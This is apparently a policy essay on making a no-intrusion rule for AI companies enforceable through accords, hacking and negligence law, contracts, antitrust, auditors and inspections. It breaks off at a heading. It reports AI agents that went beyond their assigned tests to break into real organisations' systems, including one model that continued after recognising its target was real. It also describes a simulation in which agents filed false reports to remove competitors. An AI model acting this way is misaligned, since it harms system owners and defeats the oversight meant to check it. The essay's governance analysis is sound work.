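AI companies have more to lose from a breakdown in relations than their public rivalry suggests. They share suppliers. Anthropic, Google and Meta used the same testing firm, and OpenAI was a customer of the company its agents attacked. They also sell to many of the same businesses, which have to trust an agent before they let it into their systems. A bank might forgive an AI company for an accident during a test, but it would probably reconsider using its agents if the company had ordered a break-in.

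These ties count towards *V* only if the company would lose something by breaking the rule. A supplier may not want to drop a large customer, and a customer may stay with the best model whatever its maker has done. An agreement could make the loss more certain if suppliers and customers said beforehand how they would respond to a breach.

A short race lowers *V*. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 a month. If a laboratory expects to compete for another ten months, *V* is 20 and *p* must exceed 0.4, as before. With five months left, *V* is 10 and *p* must exceed 0.67. With two months left, *V* is 4 and *F* + *V* is 9, so the laboratory gains from a breach worth 10 even if discovery is certain. Even a mistaken belief that whoever leads in a few months will stay ahead, and that rivals will be unable to punish a breach afterwards, is enough to create this incentive. A laboratory that is falling behind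 has the most reason to gamble. Fischerkeller and Harknett have a similar fear about declining states.

Outsiders weaken the agreement in two ways. A signatory gains less from the rule if outsiders keep attacking it. In the example, if half of what it fears comes from outsiders, V falls from 20 to 10. Outsiders also make it easier for signatories to attack without being blamed. In Baliga and colleagues' model, signatories would attack more if criminals with open-weight models became more active, because victims would have more reason to blame the criminals. Letting more companies join would help with the first problem, but the agreement can't include everyone who downloads a model.

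Governments can further weaken the incentive to keep the rule. A government that wants offensive agents may pay companies to develop the skills the rule is meant to restrain, and it may be reluctant to punish a company it relies on. The American treasury's concern for trade talks in 2018 was a similar conflict of interest. Since August 2026, the White House's programme against foreign criminals has also been a possible customer for American companies' hacking. This could reduce both *V* and *F* for the laboratories with the most capable models. But the government could also require a clean record for such contracts, which would give a company more to lose by breaking the rule.

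### Which companies would keep the rule

The incentive to cheat should be easier to overcome for rules about accidents than it was for rules about state operations. Companies that cheat save money and time, but a court or regulator can make cheating cost more than it saves, and no government regards weak containment as a vital interest. But companies now pay for only part of the damage when their agents get out, so if they only promised to be careful, they would probably still spend too little on containment.

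Deliberate attacks between companies in the same country also look easier to deter than attacks between states, as long as the companies expect to keep doing business with the same customers and suppliers for years. That advantage largely disappears between rivals in different countries. If those rivals also believe that the next few months will decide the race, they may be harder to restrain than states, which expect to keep dealing with each other for decades.

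## Choosing what makes the rule binding

Deterrence requires someone able and willing to impose a penalty. States rarely faced anyone like that, but AI companies are more exposed because victims can sue them, prosecutors can charge them and suppliers can drop them. These threats require different kinds of proof, however, and legislators wrote most hacking laws before AI agents could decide to hack.

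These are the main options under American law, which applies to most of the companies in the known cases:

| Instrument | Who can invoke it | What they must show | Time | Cost to the rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody directly | Nothing, since nobody decides | None set | Bad publicity |
| Prosecution for hacking | Prosecutors | Intent, beyond reasonable doubt | Years | Fines, prison for staff |
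| Civil suit for hacking | A victim that lost at least $5,000 | Intent, as more likely than not | Years | Damages, an order to stop |
| Negligence suit | A victim with a loss the law recognizes | Carelessness that caused the loss | Years | Damages |
| Contract with arbitration | Another party to the contract | A breach, however careful the company was | Weeks for an urgent order, often over a year for a final award | A sum fixed in advance |
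| Gatekeeper's terms | The gatekeeper | Whatever its terms require | Hours to months | Lost access |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised four layers of control over their most capable models: internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

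*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes the one phrase in the first layer that deals with the year's intrusions, which says companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The word "unintended" most naturally refers to what the company wanted, whereas the sample clause depends on what the system's owner allowed. On that reading, the phrase covers an agent that breaks into a statistics portal unasked, but not a company that orders its agent into a rival's servers, because that company intends the hack. The UN norm on territory had the opposite gap, because the word "knowingly" left out states that were unaware of the misuse.

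The signatories may have seen no need to mention deliberate attacks, which are usually crimes already. But none of the four layers includes a duty to tell the victim. The accord also covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, so an outside testing firm such as Irregular has made no commitment under it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation of this kind is a norm, not a binding rule. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told the same reporters that reducing the risks would take legal liability and regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define their own oversight.

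The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each should also have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than they could check under the Tech Accord. But the commitments are still voluntary, and a company could meet every deadline while its agents kept breaking into other people's systems.

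Consumer law can give a public promise some force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, though it usually can't fine them for a first deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order against further deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that falsely advertised its controls could face the same process, but it took eight years with Facebook, and it is hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December dates with the companies, so he might have to act against companies he works with.

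### Why hacking law fits unasked acts badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Other provisions punish damage, but they cover accidental damage only if the intruder accessed the computer intentionally.

The Morris worm is the best-known case of a program that spread out of control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between computers by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would set their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported having one. That rate was far too high, and thousands of computers slowed down or crashed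 because they were running repeated copies.

Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. An appeals court disagreed in 1991, holding that they only had to prove he intended the unauthorized access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

The worm resembles an AI agent that goes further than anybody wanted, but the two differ legally. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and was wrong only about how fast it would spread. OpenAI's researchers had told their agents to solve a test, and there is no evidence that they wanted anyone's computers attacked. Anthropic's tests fall in between, because people did order a break-in but thought the target was fictional. Neither company's case has an obvious person who intended to enter a real company's systems without permission, and the law does not treat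 the agent as a person.

Prosecutors might still have a case against some operators. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it, but not if they were merely careless. A company might meet this standard if it had watched its agents break out several times and then stopped keeping logs so that it wouldn't find out about the next breakout.

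A victim can sue under the same statute if its losses reach $5,000, which is easy to show because the cost of investigating counts. But it has to prove the same intentional access. The Act also bars civil claims under it for negligent software design, and an AI company could argue that a suit over a badly contained model is such a claim.

Amazon's case against Perplexity exposed a different weakness. Even though Perplexity intended its assistant to shop on Amazon, Amazon lost its preliminary injunction in the August 2026 ruling because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. That ruling still stands, but the lawsuit continues, and Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service. The ruling would probably be less useful to a company whose agents contact the victim's servers directly.

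Hugging Face chose to cooperate with OpenAI rather than confront it. Its chief executive had publicly ruled out malicious intent, so a later claim that OpenAI intended the break-in would have been awkward. California's lawsuit over unsafe testing may not depend on showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face.

### Negligence as the alternative

A negligence claim depends on the company's precautions, so no one has to work out what the agent was trying to do. The victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognizes.

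American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss. Suppose again that containment costs 10 and cuts the chance of an intrusion from 30 to 10 percent. If an intrusion would cost the victim 60, containment prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 60, or 12, so skipping it would be careless. If an intrusion would cost only 40, containment prevents an average loss of 8, and the court would excuse the company for skipping it.

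A company that expects to pay for a loss of 60 has good reason to buy containment. Without it, the company faces average damages of 0.3 × 60, or 18. Containment costs 10, and a company that buys it owes nothing even if an agent gets out, because it was careful. But if victims can identify the company only half the time, average damages fall to 9 and being careless is cheaper again, so a negligence rule still depends on attribution.

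Foreseeability is easier to prove than it was. OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the July attack, and since then every AI company has known that agents can escape from tests. If the Accord's signatories adopt minimum standards in January, a victim could use a signatory's failure to meet them as evidence of carelessness. Meeting them would not be a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an appeals court held tugboats unseaworthy for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most other tugboat owners did not supply radios either.

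The bigger obstacle is that many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property or injured anyone there. A company that pays investigators and rebuilds its servers after an agent breaks in may have mostly financial losses. It could argue that the agent damaged its data, or that it had a special relationship with the AI company, but it could not be sure of winning. Its claim would be even harder to win if the agent had read confidential files but changed nothing.

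### WhatsApp's order against NSO

WhatsApp has won an enforceable court order against deliberate intrusions by another technology company, NSO Group. NSO, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that governments use to take over phones. WhatsApp sued it in California in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices.

NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments. An appeals court rejected this in 2021, and in December 2024 the trial judge found that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California statute and WhatsApp's terms of service. She also penalized NSO for withholding evidence, including Pegasus's source code. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its losses and $167 million as punishment. The judge later cut the punishment to about $4 million, nine times the losses, but permanently barred NSO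 from targeting WhatsApp. NSO argued that the order could put it out of business.

WhatsApp's case against NSO shows that a private company can bind a foreign one without an admission or help from prosecutors. But the case took six years, and WhatsApp had unusually good evidence because the attacks passed through its servers. NSO could hardly deny that it meant to get into phones, since it sold software for doing so. An AI company that ordered attacks on a rival could face a similar judgment. The case would help a victim much less if nobody had ordered the agent to attack.

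### Terms of service and a contract between rivals

Breach of contract usually doesn't depend on intent. A company that promises its agents will stay out of a system breaks that promise if an agent gets in, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Paragraph 2 of the sample clause matches this approach.

Many companies already have contracts with their competitors because they accepted the competitors' terms of service when they opened accounts. A company can enforce these terms even when hacking law doesn't cover the conduct. In April 2022 an appeals court held that hiQ, a firm that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That November a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on copying the profiles. But terms bind only those who accept them.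 In January 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public pages while logged out.

Terms of service also let the owner cut off access before a dispute is settled. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude ahead of the release of a new model. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice in the industry. Anthropic did not need a court ruling to act, so the remedy is quick but also easy to abuse.

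A mutual agreement would be more balanced, because the same rule would apply to everyone who signed. The parties could adopt the sample clause and attach a fixed payment to each breach, so the victim wouldn't have to prove exactly what it had lost. American courts generally enforce such payments if they are a reasonable estimate of harm that is hard to calculate, but not if they are simply a punishment.

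That limit affects how much an agreement can reward honesty. Suppose a signatory owes $2 million for an intrusion it reports within 72 hours and $12 million for one it conceals. If outsiders would discover one concealed intrusion in five, hiding it costs $2.4 million on average, so reporting is slightly cheaper. A court would ask why concealment is six times as harmful. The parties could answer that stolen credentials remain usable until the victim replaces them, but they should record that reasoning in the contract.

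They could also agree to arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides disputes. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally makes an order within 15 days of receiving the file. The contract could let the tribunal demand logs and hold missing logs against the company that should have kept them. But arbitration is usually confidential, so other possible victims might learn nothing unless the contract required publication.

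The main weakness of a contract is that it normally protects only its parties. Hugging Face and Services Australia don't compete to build leading models, so they might never be invited to sign. A contract can give outsiders enforceable rights if it does so clearly. Signatories would then have to accept claims from any organization whose systems their agents entered, and they would probably agree only if the fixed payments also capped those claims.

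### What competition law allows

Rivals that agree on how to behave must also comply with the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, but judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A current case shows the risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four paying users filed a proposed class action against the four companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements.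 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's term for the request, meaning an attempt to build a barrier against smaller competitors. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but would welcome official guidance. One warned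 that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures.

The sample clause needs much less antitrust relief than a slowdown does. It mainly prohibits conduct that is already unlawful when deliberate, and no customer benefits when one laboratory breaks into another. The basic rule therefore seems not to need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

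Companies could run a legal risk if they enforced the rule with a joint boycott. In the 1930s, American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and they ran their own tribunal to catch offenders. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that this boycott was illegal, even if the copying was unlawful too. Laboratories that jointly cut off anyone who distilled their models could run into the same problem. Each laboratory can safely decide on its own whom to cut off, as Anthropic did with OpenAI.

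Safety is a weak excuse for such a boycott. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Government encouragement is not a reliable defence either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump's signature would not protect them if they also discussed prices or release dates.

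Information about attacks has more protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat, and help each other investigate one, without breaking antitrust law. A stolen credential or the address of a hostile server would normally qualify. But Congress let the Act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only briefly, so signatories should check that it is in force and not make their agreement depend on it. In 2014, before the Act passed, the Justice Department and the FTC advised that properly designed exchanges of this kind were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

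Companies can also submit a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. In October 2014 the department told CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge the firm's proposed service for sharing reports of cyberattacks. As of July 2026 the department and the FTC were updating their wider guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

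### Gatekeepers that are also rivals

No gatekeeper has quite as much power over AI agents as browser makers have over certificate authorities, and many of the gatekeepers that come closest compete with the companies they would have to punish.

| Gatekeeper | What it could withdraw | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Cloud computers | All build models and have invested in other AI companies |
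| Cloudflare and similar networks | Access to the websites they protect | Sells tools for controlling bots |
| Visa and Mastercard | Card payments by agents | Want fees from agents' purchases |
| Apple and Google | Places in their app stores | Both offer AI assistants |
| Makers of models | Access for operators that rent a model | Often compete with those operators |

Cloud companies can cut off a customer quickly. On 9 January 2021 Amazon told Parler, a social network that hosted calls for violence, that it would stop hosting the site the following night. Parler was largely offline for about a month, and a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. But Parler was a small customer. Cutting off a leading AI laboratory would cost a cloud company far more revenue, and perhaps much of the value of its investment in the laboratory. No cloud company could exclude Google this way, because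 Google has its own cloud.

Visa and Mastercard are more neutral because neither sells a leading model. They could refuse purchases by agents that hide their identity, which might help in disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. But they have little power over intrusions, because an agent can guess a password and copy files without buying anything.

The internet's address system offers a way to keep a company that controls access from judging its own rivals. Since 1999, anyone who registers an address ending in .com has had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complains that the registration was in bad faith. An outside panel decides the case, usually within a few months. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar, which controls the address but has no part in the decision, transfers it unless the loser goes to court within ten business days.

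Cloud companies could similarly require customers to accept arbitration under the sample clause, and suspend only the agents or accounts that the panel named. That would be a smaller penalty than total exclusion, so they might actually use it. Someone would have to persuade them to adopt such a term, though, and if they adopted it jointly, they would also need to consider competition law.

### Companies abroad

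Moving to another country's courts does not solve the problem of intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the intruder to know that the access is unauthorized, and European Union rules require governments to criminalize such access when it is intentional. A victim in London or Paris could face much the same difficulty as one in California when nobody ordered the agent to break in.

WhatsApp's case against NSO shows that American courts can hear a claim against a foreign company that sends attacks through American servers. Collecting damages is harder if the company keeps its assets at home. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, because more than 170 states, including the United States and China, have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. A Chinese court could therefore enforce an award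 against a Chinese laboratory, but only if the laboratory had signed an agreement to arbitrate. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation may see little reason to sign one.

Governments may eventually provide another way to make the rule binding. Rugaber and colleagues report that in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A company could use it to warn a foreign victim or ask who ran an agent, but the channel would not penalize anyone for breaking the rule. Trump also said he didn't want to cooperate much with China because the United States was ahead.

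### What a statute could add

The Accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). FTC chair Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The reporting duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill in Congress, would not apply to structured tests.

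A law that turned Accord promises into duties would still not address victims' losses. Illinois's 2008 law on fingerprints and other biometric data is a better model. People whose data a company collects without consent can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. They do not have to prove any other harm. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case.

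A similar law on agents could give the owner of a system a fixed sum for each intrusion, and a larger sum if the operator was reckless or hid the intrusion. Owners would not have to prove intent, and there would be no doubt about whether they could recover purely financial losses. The law would also bind operators that had signed no agreement, including those that use open-weight models, if the victim could find them. The total owed would need an upper limit, because a single fault could send agents into thousands of systems within hours.

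### An instrument for the sample clause

The sample clause would work best in a contract, at least at first. The leading laboratories could sign one without waiting for Congress, and it would cover things an agent did without being asked, without a dispute over anyone's intentions. Hacking law could still be used against a company that ordered an attack, and negligence law might help some victims the contract left out.

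The contract would need some terms that the clause lacks:

- Each breach carries a fixed payment, which is higher if the operator concealed the intrusion.
- Any organization whose system an agent enters can claim, whether or not it signed.
- Signatories require their testing firms and other contractors to accept the same rule.
- An arbitrator can order a signatory to produce its logs.

Companies might not accept this. Signing would expose them to claims that current law makes difficult, and a laboratory that thinks its agents are the most likely to escape would have the most to lose. Large customers could refuse to let an agent into their systems unless its operator had signed, or a government could make signing a condition of its contracts. The threat of a stricter statute might also persuade companies to sign.

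A signatory could also try to leave when the rule became inconvenient, most likely near the end of a close race. The contract should therefore require long notice, perhaps a year, and still make the company pay for any intrusion that began before it left.

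## Checking that companies and their agents keep the rule

A contract with fixed payments deters nobody if breaches stay hidden, and in 2026 most victims seem to have noticed nothing until an AI company contacted them. Somebody therefore has to look for breaches, a job that arms control treaties often give to inspectors. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 visits a year to the other's nuclear bases to count missiles and warheads. The UN norms and the US-China pledge included nothing similar.

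### Why cyber agreements had no inspectors

A satellite can photograph the silo or launcher that a missile needs, but a hacking tool is a file that an intelligence service can keep on a laptop and copy in a second. An inspector who found no tools would therefore have learned almost nothing. Outsiders usually see a tool only when somebody uses it, and they often miss it even then.

Governments couldn't solve this by declaring their tools, because many tools stop working once others know about them. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency reportedly used for more than five years, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft didn't know about. After thieves obtained the tool, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published EternalBlue in April. It no longer worked on updated computers, but the NotPetya attackers used it that June against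 computers without the fix.

Unlike a missile, a cyber tool may stop working after a government shows it to inspectors, because the tool's targets could then repair the flaws it exploits. The inspectors' governments could also copy the tool.

Inspectors could have checked conduct instead of tools, but they would have needed records of intelligence operations. Those records would have shown which foreign networks a government had entered, and the government would then have lost its access to them.

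### What is different about companies

The sample clause forbids an act, so an inspector needs to know which systems a company's agents entered and whether the owners had agreed, not what the agents are able to exploit. Agents usually leave that evidence on servers the company owns or rents, in transcripts of their commands and often of their reasoning. An AI company also has less to lose from opening these records than an intelligence service would, because an intelligence service depends on secret access to other people's networks.

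Companies still have secrets to protect, since transcripts can contain customers' private data, details of how a laboratory trains its models, and unfixed software flaws. A laboratory would not let a competitor read them, but it could show them to an outsider who had promised confidentiality. If a company hacks on a government's behalf, the government would probably classify the records, and the original obstacle would return. No inspector can read the records of an agent that a company runs secretly on somebody else's machines.

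### Checks inside the company

The voluntary White House Accord calls for an internal checking team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Mascellino, the committee receives reports from the other two and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

A company's internal team can see the most. Anthropic's own staff found the company's four intrusions, although their first search missed one. But an internal team works for the managers whose decisions it criticizes, and those managers decide what to publish.

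OpenAI already has a board committee of this kind, the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who will join the committee's work. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had used its authority to delay model releases. So a board committee can do more than receive reports. But Kolter described delays to releases, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never due for release. A committee checking the sample clause would also need reports on tests and internal use.

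### What outside investigators saw at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began a planned two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out, for a total of six days there. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

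The investigators had to answer seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and what the agents did and why. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the extent of the security breach, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. The period under study formally began on 26 June. Fortune gave it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

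They could not run the research model that led the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300.

They tested whether this set of transcripts was complete by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the results, they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who depends on a company for records could use this method, but it was limited here because OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board.

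Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

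The investigators still had enough access to find evidence on whether anyone had ordered the attack. They found that the agents' original instructions told them to use only one specified flaw in each test, which supports OpenAI's account that nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also hired a security company, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own, according to OpenAI's technical report.

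OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from redactions they had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted they had worried that the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls. Any inspector who depends on invitations will face the same pressure, so a contract should give inspectors a right of entry.

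### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

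Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), and these suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

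An outsider who has only a company's report can therefore judge whether the argument follows from the evidence and whether the public version fairly represents the private one, but not whether the evidence is accurate or complete. Under the sample clause, such an auditor could read that a company had searched its logs and found no intrusions, but couldn't check either claim.

Anthropic has since offered more, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and has begun talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

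The additional access produced a sharper disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what sort of evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on the rest.

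In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because outsiders who see only verdicts cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She also argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove.

The sample clause is much easier to check than a claim that risk is low. An auditor has to find out whether an agent entered a system, whether the owner had agreed, and whether the company told the owner within 72 hours. Redactions would also do less harm, because a victim needs the dates, the commands and the list of stolen credentials, but doesn't need to know how the company trained the model.

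Finding the breach is harder. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its wider search. If four of them recorded an intrusion, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about one chance in 12,000 of finding any. The auditor would have to search all of them with software and test that software, perhaps by adding invented intrusions to the records and counting how many the software finds.

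The auditor also needs some independence from the company. OpenAI set the dates its investigators could cover, and the questions they agreed on with the company left out possible attacks on other targets. A contract could let the auditor choose the dates and questions, and tell victims directly about anything it found. Preferably, someone other than the company should choose the auditor, since an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

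### Rules trained into the agents

A government that accepts a cyber norm has to persuade its commanders and intelligence officers to follow it, and they may disagree with the diplomats who negotiated it. An AI company can train a rule into a model, and every copy then starts with the same training. Outside evaluators can also put the model in the same tempting situation a thousand times and count the violations, a test that no state would let a rival run on its hackers.

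Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of things Claude must never do, including engaging in cyber operations that are clearly meant to cause harm and could do substantial damage. Because this rule depends on the operation's purpose, it probably doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a statistics portal to finish a research task. The constitution's more general guidance is more useful here, since it tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and to report that it can't do a task rather than get around a safeguard.

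The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to obey the law, stay within the scope their users have agreed to, and limit side effects. That would rule out most intrusions, but the model has to infer that entering someone else's server is illegal or out of scope. Neither document has a rule as direct as paragraph 1 of the sample clause, though developers could easily add one.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and carried on, even though Anthropic had already published its warning about situations that seem unreal. So an auditor has to test the model as well as read the rules.

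Even models from the same company can behave very differently in tests. When Anthropic recreated its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action more than twice as often as two newer models. An auditor would therefore have to test each model separately.

Even an agent that broke the rule in only 1 percent of runs would break it 10,000 times in a million runs. Cotra also warns that it is hard to tell whether a company has improved a model's conduct or only taught it to do well on tests of conduct.

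### When agents report each other

Agents could also watch one another and report violations at a scale no human inspector could match. They may notice things the operator would prefer to overlook. But a rival's agent may gain from making a false accusation.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated markets:

- In the marketing simulation, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims.
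- In the chatbot simulation, two agents at a time answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, banned harmful content and violations of privacy.
- In the fishing simulation, agents took fish from a shared lake, and the stock could collapse if they took too many. The rules came from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

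Each simulation ran for 15 rounds, and half of the agents were likely to break the rules. The researchers had trained some of these agents on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to the three markets. They instructed others to win at all costs, and in some versions also hinted that they should misuse the reporting system or explicitly ordered them to. A separate language model judged which agents had actually broken the rules.

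#### How the simple scheme failed

Under the simplest scheme, any agent could report any other, and a single report permanently removed the accused agent from the market. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents with the unrelated bad training filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents lost their places almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse the reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor.

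In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, since a fishing agent gains most when an agent that takes too many fish is removed, while a marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not. Agents ordered to win by any means were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports emptied the fishing market within three rounds.

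#### How the researchers repaired it

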